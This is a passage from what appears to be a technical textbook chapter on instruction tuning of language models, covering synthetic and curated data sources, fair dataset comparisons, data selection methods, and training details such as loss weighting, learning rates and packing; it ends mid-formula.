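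The most important difference between Self-Instruct and Alpaca is the choice of models. Self-Instruct trained GPT-3 on its own outputs, while Alpaca used text-davinci-003, a commercial assistant, as the teacher and LLaMA 7B, a small base model from Meta, as the student. The student therefore learned to give the answers that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 to give. Wang and colleagues had already found that a better teacher helps. Their model did 10% better in human evaluation when they used text-davinci-003 to rewrite the outputs in the Self-Instruct dataset before training.

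Five of Alpaca's creators compared its responses with its teacher's in a blind test, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. This was surprisingly good for a model that cost under $100 to tune, although later work on imitation models found that graders are easily impressed by a familiar style. Alpaca's responses were also short, like its teacher's, and it made up facts more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974.

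*WizardLM* introduced Evol-Instruct, which makes existing instructions harder. It starts with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and rewrites them over four rounds. In each round, a program picks one of six prompts at random for each instruction and sends both to ChatGPT. Five of the prompts ask for a more difficult version, for instance by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning. For "Write an email to my landlord", the constraint might be that the email must cite the tenancy agreement and propose two dates for the repair. The constraint prompt limits each addition to 10 to 20 words so that difficulty rises gradually. The sixth prompt asks for a new and rarer instruction in the same domain.

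ChatGPT then answers the new instruction, and a filter checks for signs of failure. One rule rejects an instruction if the response contains the word "sorry" and is under 80 words long, because this often means that the model could not follow the instruction. But such a response may also be a correct refusal or an honest admission that the question has no answer, so a dataset filtered this way will contain few examples of either.

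*WizardLM* compares its model with Vicuna, using 70,000 training examples for each. Human annotators preferred the model trained on evolved instructions, by 12.4 percentage points on the researchers' own test set and 3.8 on Vicuna's. The researchers conclude that evolved instructions are superior to those from people. They are probably better for teaching a model to handle complicated requests. But the researchers prompted ChatGPT to make instructions "a bit harder to handle" for well-known AI systems. The prompt required the rewritten instructions to be understandable to people, but not to be ones that anyone would want to ask.

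Magpie uses no seed tasks. It relies on the chat template, in which the software normally fills in the user's message and the model writes only the assistant's turn. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 Instruct, a tuned model from Meta, only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then wrote a request, because that is the most likely text to follow the marker. The researchers put this request in the template as if a user had typed it and let the model answer.

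Repeating this produced 4 million instructions. On a server with four GPUs, the smaller of the two Llama models wrote 3 million of them in about an hour and a half, but took about 50 hours to answer them. More than half of the instructions in the larger model's dataset sought information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics, and Xu and colleagues say this mix resembles what real users ask for. The quality ratings are less informative, because Llama 3 Instruct also wrote the instructions it graded.

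Xu and colleagues suspect that the model implicitly memorizes the instructions it was tuned on. If they are right, Magpie recovers an approximation of Meta's private training data. Its requests might then resemble those of real users more closely than Self-Instruct's do, since Meta presumably worked hard to collect realistic ones. But they can then only be as representative as Meta's were, which outsiders can't check.

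| Method | Source of the requests | Source of the responses | Instructions | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, from 175 human-written seeds | GPT-3 | 52,445 | About $600 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, from the same seeds | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 | Under $500 |
| Evol-Instruct | ChatGPT, rewriting Alpaca's instructions | ChatGPT | 250,000 | 624,000 calls to ChatGPT |
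| Magpie | Llama 3 Instruct, from the chat template | Llama 3 Instruct | 4 million | 820 GPU-hours |

### Teachers, filters and rewriting

Developers now combine these methods. They gather requests from many sources, such as people, logs and models, and sample responses from strong teacher models. They then filter the results and rewrite some of them. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data, made instruction data for its Olmo 3 models this way.

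A strong teacher model is cheaper than a contractor and has more knowledge of many subjects, but its responses may be unlike anything the student would write. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) contrasts off-policy data, which come from stronger models or curated collections, with on-policy data, which the model in training produces itself. Off-policy data are cost-effective, but they train a model on responses it is unlikely to generate. On-policy data avoid this mismatch but require more computing, and training can become unstable if the model's own responses are poor. Song is writing mainly about preference data, but supervised training on a teacher's answers involves the same mismatch.

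Developers often filter instruction data using another model's quality scores. One measure available for Magpie's data uses a reward model to score the dataset's response, *r*\*, and the untuned base model's response to the same request, *r*(base). If *r*\* − *r*(base) is positive, the reward model rates the dataset's response higher, and the base model may learn something from the example. If it is negative, a developer might drop the example. Any bias in the scoring model therefore affects which examples are kept. Song cites findings that AI judges favour longer responses and responses from their own model family.

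The hand-made part of such a mixture can be very small. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) spent about a year producing 2,782 expert-curated examples in Arabic and English. They added these to a general collection of about three million, so the experts' work made up roughly 0.1% of the total.

Companies may object to others using their models as teachers. When Taori and colleagues released Alpaca in 2023, they barred commercial use partly because OpenAI's terms of use prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models. Their other reasons were LLaMA's non-commercial licence and the lack of adequate safety measures. Researchers can avoid commercial services by using teachers with openly available weights, as Xu and colleagues did, although those models have licences too. A developer can also train its own teachers, as in the 2026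 recipe from the first section, in which specialist copies of a model teach a single student.

### Examples built from a written standard

Some datasets are based on a statement of how a model should behave. For safe completions, described in the previous section, OpenAI had a model consult a written safety policy while answering. Sencar and colleagues had human experts do a similar job with a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law.

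Under the framework, a response should separate facts from moral judgements, make clear where scholars agree and differ, and point out questionable assumptions in the question. The framework doesn't prescribe an answer to every question. Seven paid experts, all with doctorates or working towards one, applied it in three teams. An expert entered a question and labelled each of three language models' answers great, acceptable or unacceptable. The question went into the dataset only if at least one answer was unacceptable. An expert then wrote a better response, edited one of the models' answers, or adapted material from other sources, and colleagues reviewed the result.

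About 42% of the questions are theological, and the others cover politics, medicine, gender, finance and other subjects. Even here, the experts adopted about a fifth of the responses word for word from a language model, and a model also corrected the grammar and translated every example. When reviewers could not agree on a response, the team left the example out. OpenAI similarly told its labelers to skip unclear prompts. Both practices probably leave the data with the least coverage of cases in which people disagree.

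To measure the effect, Sencar and colleagues tuned a 4-billion-parameter model twice, with and without the new examples. The three team leaders compared the two versions' responses to 150 new questions without knowing which version had produced which. They preferred the version trained on the new examples in 51.3% of judgements and the other in 14.4%. In the rest, they found the responses equally good or both inadequate. This is a large effect for an addition of 0.1% to the training data, though scores on standard benchmarks changed little.

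This result should be discounted somewhat, partly because the three judges had helped create the framework and had written the test questions. They also agreed poorly on individual questions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although all three preferred the new version overall. The new version's responses averaged 340 words against 152, and longer responses won more often. Some of this length is intended, since the framework asks for context and explanation, but the judges may also have rewarded length for its own sake. The new version won 80% of judgements and lost 7% on one team's questions, but won only 33% and lost 21% on another's, where its advantage was not statistically significant.

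The test questions were also close to the training questions. Sencar and colleagues used a language model to represent each question as a list of numbers, so that questions with related meanings get a similarity near 1 and random pairs get about 0. The median similarity between a test question and its nearest training question was 0.45, compared with 0.50 among the training questions themselves. So the test mostly consisted of new questions on subjects the experts had already covered. Six of the 150 test questions closely rephrased a training question, though removing them would lower the win rate by at most two percentage points. The experiment shows that a small, careful dataset can teach a model to answer familiar kinds of question as its makers want, but it provides much less evidence about questions on subjects they never considered.

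The target was also the framework rather than the user's intent. Sencar and colleagues state that their data do not represent what Muslims in general believe, and a user might want an answer from another point of view, or no moral guidance at all. The experts partly accounted for this by counting it as a failure when a model brought an Islamic framing into a question asked in general terms. In Gabriel's terms, targeting the framework is alignment with a community's values. The framework has an advantage over a contractor's guess because it is written down, so users can read it and object.

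### What this does to the first premise

Premise 1 is that the example responses show what the people asking would want. But the person with the need does not normally write or approve the response in any of these methods. Templates involve no such person, and contractors and volunteers imagine one. Logs contain requests from real people, but a chatbot wrote the responses. In most machine-written data, a model invents the need and also writes the response.

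The premise can still hold. A stranger can recognise a good summary or a working program without having asked for it, and a strong model usually can too. For requests like these, a teacher model's answer may well be closer to what the user wanted than what a tired contractor would write. The premise is weakest where the answer depends on something only the user knows, such as the names the bakery's owner has already rejected, or on values that people don't share. Filtering makes this worse when it removes refusals, admissions of ignorance and cases on which experts disagree.

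When a teacher model writes the examples, premise 1 becomes a claim about how well that model's own training worked, rather than how well human writers understand users. The first three premises must then also hold for the teacher. It must have learned from examples that showed what users want, responded in the same way to new requests, and picked up nothing harmful, including traits that no reader would notice in its answers. A developer who uses a teacher's responses as evidence of what users want is therefore assuming that instruction tuning, or some later stage of training, has already succeeded once. If the teacher also learned from a teacher, the developer is assuming the same about the earlier model's training.

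## How datasets are compared and selected

A developer who has gathered a few million examples by these methods still has to choose which examples to use. The obvious test is to tune a model on each dataset and compare the models. This works only if the models are otherwise the same, and in published comparisons they often aren't.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Let *Q*(*D*; *M*, *n*, *S*, *T*) be the score on test *T* after a developer tunes base model *M* on *n* tokens of dataset *D* with training settings *S*. A fair comparison of datasets *A* and *B* reports

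*Q*(*A*; *M*, *n*, *S*, *T*) − *Q*(*B*; *M*, *n*, *S*, *T*)

with the same base model, number of tokens, settings and test on both sides. A good base model can make up for poor data, and a larger dataset can win through its size. The settings include how many times training passes over the data. The test also has to be neutral, since a dataset will look good on a test that shares its questions.

Training models is expensive, so researchers often compare their own model with ones that other groups have released. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared models tuned on 6,000 examples with Vicuna, which its developers had tuned on 125,000 examples using their own settings. They also compared their models with a supervised version of Zephyr, which scored so poorly that they suspected it wasn't its developers' best version.

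A developer comparing datasets of different sizes can't hold both the number of passes and the number of updates fixed. Suppose one model trains on 50,000 examples and another on a selected tenth of them. Three passes over each dataset give the first model ten times as many updates, while equalizing the updates means the second trains on each of its examples ten times as often. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) kept the number of passes equal, so training took 14 minutes on the selected data and 80 on the full data. The cleanest control is a random subset with the same number of tokens as the selected one, because then only the choice of examples differs.

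### Twelve datasets on one base model

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, ran an early controlled comparison, now known as the first Tülu study. They tuned Meta's LLaMA 13B separately on each of 12 public datasets, put all the data into the same chat format, and gave every model the same tests. The table shows some of the results, where higher is better. The last column is the model's win rate against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 as the judge.

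| Training data | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM) | Several languages (TydiQA) | Programming (Codex-Eval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Flan V2, academic tasks | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| CoT, answers with written reasoning | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
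| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca, Alpaca requests answered by GPT-4 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of seven datasets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

On each of these five tests, a different single dataset did best. The mixture, which became Tülu, had the best average, although it came first on only two of the study's six tests. Each dataset mostly improved the skills it had examples of. Training on CoT, which is full of worked solutions, nearly tripled the mathematics score. Training on ShareGPT, which contains little non-English text, lowered the multilingual score from 43.2 to 30.5, probably because the model lost some of what it had learned in pretraining. Self-Instruct, which had greatly improved GPT-3, made LLaMA worse on every test for which the base model had a score.

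ShareGPT's 70.5% win rate on open-ended requests is harder to interpret. Across the models, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's responses. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 was just counting tokens, but conclude that its preferences don't depend only on the models' ability. The datasets also differed in size, and ShareGPT had more than 40 times as much response text as Dolly, whose model won 13.7% of its comparisons. A developer can therefore use the study to choose which public dataset to download for a given purpose, but not to tell which would be better if they were the same size.

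The base model mattered about as much as the tuning data. When tuned on the same mixture, Pythia 6.9B averaged 26.2 across the tests, LLaMA 7B averaged 38.3, and Llama 2 7B averaged 45.7.

### A thousand tuned models

The best dataset for one base model may not be the best for another. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* with 1,070 training runs. They took 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters, developed mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese, and tuned each on ten English datasets of general requests, code, mathematics and academic tasks. For the main comparison, they drew 1,000 random examples from each dataset and used the same settings throughout. They ran 12 benchmarks and reported results mainly for ten of the models, because the evaluation conditions for the other two were inconsistent.

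Alpaca and UltraChat, a set of dialogues written by ChatGPT, improved most scores. LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, brought smaller gains than either. The FLAN data lowered most scores. One exception was Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark that the FLAN data included examples from.

The best predictor of improvement was the perplexity of the training data for the base model. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a response of *N* tokens, it is

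PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ⱼ)

where *p*ⱼ is the probability the model gave to the *j*-th token. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to produce larger gains. Average length predicted gains only modestly. Similarity in meaning between the training data and the benchmark had a correlation of just 0.11 with improvement, which was not statistically significant, although mathematics data did help with mathematics and code data with code.

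One explanation is that training works best when it builds on what the model can already do. But the ten datasets differ in many ways at once, so perplexity may partly reflect another difference, such as length. Liu and colleagues found that examples with high perplexity typically have very short responses, and some of the FLAN data has only 22 words per example, compared with 397 for UltraChat. Because Harada and colleagues equalised the number of examples rather than tokens, training on UltraChat used about 18 times as much text as training on that FLAN data.

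Across all the base models, scores on benchmarks that needed similar skills rose and fell together. Models from the same family responded alike, and gains on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, carried over to its Chinese and Japanese versions even though all the training was in English. The relationships between datasets varied much more from model to model. Two datasets could have complementary effects on one model and conflicting effects on another. Some models gained from almost every dataset while others hardly improved, so a developer can't safely copy a mixture that worked on a different model.

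More data didn't reliably help. In a separate experiment on three of the models, 20,000 examples gave no consistent advantage over 1,000.

Harada and colleagues also looked at where training changed the network. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. The changes were largest near the output, but their size was most strongly correlated with improvement in the layers about 60% of the way up the stack. The changes in those layers were also the most similar from one model to another. This suggests that the middle layers play a large part in following instructions, but the evidence is only correlational. Testing this would require tuning only those layers and seeing whether the gains remained.

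### How selection methods work

These studies compare whole datasets, but a dataset usually contains good and bad examples. Selection methods try to find the good ones without training a model on every subset.

The simplest way to select examples is to ask another model to grade them. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each response in the Alpaca dataset from 0 to 5 and kept those that scored at least 4.5, which left 9,229 of 52,002 examples. They trained a model called AlpaGasus on these. Three people compared its 13-billion-parameter version with one trained on all of Alpaca, using 160 prompts. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 4.0, which kept 39,000 examples, most of the advantage disappeared.

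Grading examples one at a time can leave a developer with many near-copies of the same good example. Liu and colleagues' method, Deita, therefore combines quality with diversity. They first trained two small scoring models. To do this, they took 2,000 Alpaca examples, had ChatGPT rewrite each one five times to make it progressively more complex or better answered, and asked it to score all six versions side by side. When ChatGPT graded examples separately, it gave most of them similar scores. The selection then works as follows:

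1. Give each example a complexity score *c* and a quality score *q*, and multiply them to get *s* = *q* × *c*.
2. Sort the examples from the highest *s* to the lowest.
3. Go down the list, adding each example unless its similarity to one already chosen is 0.9 or more.
4. Stop when the budget is full.

This is similarity in meaning, measured much as Sencar and colleagues measured it. (The published algorithm labels it a distance, but the rule only makes sense for a similarity.) With a budget of two and invented scores, the procedure looks like this:

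| Request | *q* | *c* | *s* | Highest similarity to a chosen example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email my landlord about the heating, citing the lease and proposing two dates | 5 | 4 | 20 | – | Chosen |
| Write to my landlord about the heating, cite the lease and suggest two dates | 4.5 | 4 | 18 | 0.96 | Skipped |
| Explain a heat pump to a ten-year-old | 5 | 3 | 15 | 0.41 | Chosen |
| Name a warm colour | 5 | 1 | 5 | – | Not reached |

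The last request has a perfect answer, but its score is far too low for selection. Multiplying by complexity makes simple requests rare in the final dataset, even if users make them often.

A developer who wants a model to be good at one particular task can use that task to guide the selection. The method in *LESS* (2024) relies on gradients. The gradient of an example is a list of numbers, one for each trainable parameter, that describes how changing the parameter would affect the model's loss on that example. If training takes a small step of size η on example *z*, the loss on a target example *v* changes by approximately

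−η × (∇ℓ(*v*) · ∇ℓ(*z*))

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so learning *z* also helps with *v*. The method computes a refined version of this for every candidate and selects those that should help most with a few examples of the target task. It was better than topic-matching methods at finding examples that need the same kind of reasoning. This fits Harada and colleagues' finding that similarity of meaning predicts little. The method's drawback for a general assistant is that someone must supply the target examples, and nobody has a complete sample of what users will ask.

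Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Mining*, instead predicted the value of data from features that are cheap to measure. They built 129 datasets of 1,000 examples each by mixing four sources in random proportions, tuned Llama 2 7B on each one, and measured the loss *L* on 80 requests with answers written by GPT-4. A lower loss means that the tuned model gives GPT-4's answers a higher probability, so "quality" here means making a model more like GPT-4. They then fitted a linear formula:

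log *L* ≈ 0.0274 − 0.0078*R* + 0.4421*U* − 0.3212*N* − 0.1520*C*

*R* is the average score from a reward model, and *U*, *N* and *C* are automatic ratings of how understandable, natural and coherent the responses are. One of the 129 datasets had *R* = 2.929, *U* = 0.790, *N* = 0.755 and *C* = 0.959, which gives

0.0274 − 0.0228 + 0.3493 − 0.2425 − 0.1458 = −0.0344

and a predicted loss of about 0.966. The measured loss was 0.960. Another dataset had *R* = 0.114, *U* = 0.799, *N* = 0.738 and *C* = 0.917. Its predicted loss is 1.003, and the measured loss was 1.048. The formula puts these two in the right order but predicts less than half of the gap between them, even though both were among the data used to fit it. Overall it explains about 52% of the variation.

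It also treats responses that are easier to understand as worse. Cao and colleagues suggest that translation examples may have distorted the rating. Understandability and naturalness also mostly rise and fall together in their data, which makes it hard to estimate the separate effect of each. Under either explanation, the result is not a good reason to write responses that are harder to understand.

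### Random selection and long responses

A selection method is worth using only if it beats methods that take almost no effort. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 6,000 examples from each of two pools to fine-tune LLaMA 13B. The stronger pool held 300,000 examples from well-regarded datasets, and the weaker one held 100,000 from Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and FLAN. They scored the resulting models on MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to grade responses to 80 two-part questions on a ten-point scale.

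| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest instructions | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| ChatGPT's direct quality scores, from a sample of 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Deita's complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Deita's quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |

In the weaker pool, picking the longest responses did as well as Deita's trained quality scorer. Direct scoring by ChatGPT, which is close to the AlpaGasus method, did worse than random selection in both pools. Chen and colleagues had found that AlpaGasus beat a random 9,000 examples from Alpaca, so the benefit seems to depend on the pool and the details of the grading. Random selection from the weaker pool scored 4.93 in this comparison but 4.34 in another of Liu and colleagues' experiments. Many of the differences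 between methods are smaller than that gap, so luck may also matter.

The full Deita procedure did better, scoring 6.46 on the stronger pool. Part of its advantage could come from selecting longer examples. To train the quality scorer, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to improve responses, in part by adding detail. Deita also adds up the scores of all the turns in a conversation, which favours long conversations. With the number of examples fixed at 6,000, longer examples mean more training text.

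Whether longer responses make better training data depends on how the results are measured. Training on them improves scores on MT-Bench, which an AI judge grades. In Harada and colleagues' study, where only two of the 12 benchmarks used an AI judge, length mattered little. Cao and colleagues measured loss instead and found that longer responses were associated with slightly worse results. These differences would make sense if some of the benefit of length came from AI judges scoring answers higher for being long.

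The other methods also have mixed records against random selection. In *LESS*, subsets containing 5% of the data beat random ones by two to five points and often beat the full dataset, but the researchers had chosen them for the tasks used in testing. Cao and colleagues selected 1,000 examples from OpenOrca, a set of responses from OpenAI's models. Training on these gave a loss of 0.958, compared with 1.001 for 1,000 random examples, but the losses were equal at 20,000 examples. A model trained on 10,000 selected examples averaged 58.65 on four general benchmarks, compared with 58.74 for one trained on 10,000 random examples.

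Selection therefore seems most useful when the budget is small, the pool contains a lot of bad data, or the developer has a specific task in mind. For a large general dataset, there is less reason to do more than remove obvious errors and duplicates.

### Quality against coverage

Coverage is the range of requests that a whole dataset includes, while quality is a property of each example. Selecting examples for quality can reduce coverage, and a study from April 2026 may show this effect.

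Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, judged an example by whether it helps a model when placed in the prompt. For each candidate, their method finds 32 requests with similar meanings, sorts them into five groups and takes the most complex from each. It then measures how difficult each of these five is for the model:

difficulty = PPL(response given the instruction) / PPL(response alone)

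The method measures the difficulty again with the candidate in the prompt as a worked example. If the difficulty falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the candidate's influence on that request is 0.15. The candidate's total influence gives more weight to requests less similar to the candidate, so it can't score well just by reducing the difficulty of near-copies. The method then picks the candidates with the highest totals, skipping any that are too similar to one already chosen.

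The examples that helped most were usually not the hardest ones. The top tenth by influence and the top tenth by difficulty shared only 10% to 14% of their examples, close to the roughly 10% expected from two unrelated rankings.

Han and Huang tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on two datasets, GPT-4's answers to Alpaca requests and WizardLM's evolved instructions. In all four combinations of model and dataset, an AI judge preferred the model trained on the 10% of the data their method selected to the model trained on all of it. The models trained on the selected data also did better on most of the benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning and summarising. But on IFEval, which uses a program to check requirements such as word limits, the models trained on the full data scored about 2 to 6.5 points higher in all four combinations. They also beat models trained on data chosen by the four other selection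 methods Han and Huang tried, including Deita.

They conclude that following instructions depends more on having enough data than on having the best data. A plausible reason is that larger datasets cover more rare requirements. Suppose one example in a thousand asks for a response without commas. A dataset of 50,000 has about 50 such examples, and a random tenth of it has about five. A selected tenth may have none, because learning an odd restriction from one request is unlikely to help a model with others. Methods that score examples separately can give low or unremarkable scores to the ones that teach rare requirements.

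But the experiment doesn't establish this. Every model made three passes over its data, so the full-data models received about ten times as many updates. The extra training may explain why they did better on IFEval. It may also have eroded the base model's knowledge and lowered their scores on the other benchmarks, in which case any small subset would have looked good. Training on a random 10% would have helped to separate these explanations, but Han and Huang included a random baseline only in a separate medical experiment. They cite a 2025 paper by Moon and colleagues on how inconsistent training setups confound this kind of research.

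Other results do suggest that coverage matters. In the medical experiment, Llama trained on the selected 30% of the data scored 65.3 on a test covering several medical subjects, against 71.3 with the full data, though it did slightly better on a set of exam questions. AlpaGasus scored lower on MMLU than the model trained on the full Alpaca data (38.8 against 40.9 for the smaller model), and its leads on three other benchmarks were all under a point. In the tests on *Super-NaturalInstructions* described in the previous section, adding new tasks helped much more than adding examples of old ones.

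A small, high-quality dataset can improve a model's typical answers while leaving it less able to meet unusual requirements. An overall win rate may not show this loss, because most test requests don't include such requirements. The loss matters for premise 2, that a tuned model responds to new requests as its examples would suggest.

### Moving the budget to where the model fails

A developer can also test the tuned model for gaps in coverage and add data where it fails. Dou and Yang (2026) automated this process in *MOSAIC*. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned, and set three goals: resisting harmful requests spread over several turns, answering harmless requests that look risky, and meeting requirements that a program can check. Each goal had its own training data, divided into groups by features such as the kind of attack or restriction.

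Each round of training had a budget of one million tokens. An evaluation then recorded how often and in what way the model failed on each group, and a software agent used this record to choose the next mixture. Each round started from the original model, so earlier training didn't affect the results. The base model, token budget and settings stayed the same across rounds, which a fair comparison requires.

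In the first round, half the budget went to examples of resisting harmful requests. The safety score rose from 2.76 to 3.23 out of 5, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 4.67 to 3.64. By the third round, the agent had settled on 35% for safety, 45% for harmless requests and 20% for checkable requirements. It kept these shares for the last two rounds and changed only the examples within each part. The safety score still went from 4.46 to 3.97 and then to 4.67. Dou and Yang attribute these changes to the choice of examples, but with one run per round, some of them may be due to chance.

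They then tested the final model on separate benchmarks, alongside a model tuned on a random million-token mixture. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Successful attacks (X-Teaming) | Successful attacks (Crescendo) | Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | Harmless requests refused (PHTest) | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further tuning | 76.0 | 91.0 | 4.7 | 11.0 | 74.7 |
| Random mixture | 1.0 | 17.0 | 17.7 | 36.3 | 47.3 |
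| MOSAIC's final mixture | 15.0 | 63.0 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 78.2 |

The random mixture made the model much safer against attacks, but the model also refused over a third of the harmless requests in one test and lost much of its ability to follow precise instructions. MOSAIC's mixture avoided both problems but let many more attacks through. The search can't determine which model is better, because that depends on how a developer weighs unnecessary refusals against harmful answers.

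The comparison also favours MOSAIC, which had five attempts with feedback while the random mixture had one. Dou and Yang acknowledge that they have not yet tested it against stronger alternatives, such as simple rules for shifting the budget. The method also adds data only for failures that its evaluation detects, so if no test includes a kind of request that the model handles badly, the budget for that request stays the same.

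## How the training is done

The training software measures how well the model predicts the responses in a batch of examples, adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions, and repeats this with the next batch. The details of this loop determine how much each example influences the model, and some examples have hardly any influence.

### The loss

The number that training tries to reduce is called the loss. For one example, it is

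*L* = −(Σ *m*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / (Σ *m*ᵢ)

The sums run over every token in the instruction and the response. *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to token *i* given the tokens before it, and log is the natural logarithm. The mask *m*ᵢ is 1 for response tokens and 0 for instruction tokens, so the model takes the instruction as input but is not trained to predict it.

Suppose the instruction is "What is the capital of Tanzania?" and the response has three tokens: "Dod", "oma" and the marker that closes the assistant's turn. The probabilities in this example are invented.

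| Token | *m* | *p* | −log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token of the question | 0 | – | Ignored |
| "Dod" | 1 | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| "oma" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Closing marker | 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The loss is (1.609 + 0.105 + 0.693) / 3, or about 0.80. It would be zero if the model gave every response token a probability of 1. The closing marker counts toward the loss like any other response token, which is how the model learns to stop.

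A language model computes a raw score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The loss pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is that token's probability. In the example, the push is 0.8 for "Dod", 0.5 for the closing marker and 0.1 for "oma", so training raises the scores of the least likely correct tokens the most. This model may have given a higher probability to "Dar", the start of Dar es Salaam, which was Alpaca's wrong answer.

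The software always supplies the correct preceding tokens, so the model gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. For example, it learns to predict "oma" after "Dod", even if it would have written "Dar" by itself.

### Long and short responses

Training software can combine the losses of all the examples in a batch in two natural ways. Suppose a batch contains one response of 10 tokens and another of 1,000.

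| Method | Weight of each token in the short response | Weight of each token in the long response | Short response's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1/1,010 | 1/1,010 | 1% |
| Average each example, then average the examples | 1/20 | 1/2,000 | 50% |

Under the second method, a token in the short response counts 100 times as much as one in the long response.

Developers can switch between these methods by accident. While developing Tülu 3, a family of open models, researchers at the Allen Institute noticed that their models did worse than those trained with other software. *Tulu 3* (2024) traces most of the gap to how a popular library combined losses. When a batch is too big for a computer's memory, the software processes it in pieces. The library averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results, so the size of the pieces changed how much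 each example counted. The researchers fixed this by adding up the losses of all tokens without dividing, which weights every token equally. This generally gave better results on their early data mixtures.

Weighting all tokens equally could be a problem for behaviour that usually takes few words, such as asking clarifying questions, refusing requests and admitting ignorance. A 20-token clarifying question has a fiftieth of the weight of a 1,000-token essay, so a developer who wants a model to ask such questions may need to include many of them in the training data.

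### Learning rate, passes and luck

The learning rate sets the size of each update. If it is too low, the model barely changes, and if it is too high, the model can lose what it learned in pretraining. After a search, the Tülu 3 team chose 5 × 10⁻⁶ for their 8-billion-parameter model and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for their 70-billion-parameter model, both built on Meta's Llama 3.1. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute's own base models needed significantly higher rates. The best rate also depends on the batch size and on how the software combines losses, so a developer can't safely copy a rate from another recipe.

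An epoch is one pass over the training data. In the Tülu 3 team's tests, two epochs worked best and training for longer brought no further improvement.

Results also depend on the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. With three different seeds, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 on its developers' benchmarks. This 2.6-point spread is larger than many of the differences between data selection methods in the previous section. The smaller model varied by only 0.3 points across five seeds. The choice of chat template also affected results, moving the average of an early version from 51.6 to 53.0.

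### Packing, loss on the instruction and noise

Computers process a batch as a rectangular grid, so the software pads short examples to match the longest one. In a batch of one 10-token and one 1,000-token example, 990 positions are padding, which is nearly half the grid. Packing saves computation by joining several examples into one long sequence, but the model may then use one example as context for another unless the software blocks attention between them.

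The Allen Institute's newer Olmo 3 models use packing for instruction tuning. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), training ran eight times faster after the team switched to software that introduced packing along with other changes. The team tested packing directly at an earlier stage of training, when they were teaching the base model to handle long documents. Fitting whole documents together worked substantially better than joining all the text and cutting it at fixed lengths, but that result may not carry over to short conversations.

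Masking the instruction is standard, but Shi and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) that training on the instruction as well can help when instructions are long and responses short, or when there are few examples. In these cases the responses alone contain little text to learn from, and the model can easily memorise them.

Some developers also discourage memorising by adding noise, in the form of small random amounts, to the model's embeddings during training. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token. Jain and colleagues reported in *NEFTune* (2023) that this raised the win rate of a Llama 2 model tuned on Alpaca from about 30% to 65% on AlpacaEval. The noise also made responses longer, so some of the gain may come from the AI judge's preference for length. The published settings for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 don't include noise.

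### Training fewer parameters

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter in the model, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. For a matrix *W*₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA uses

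*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) × *BA*

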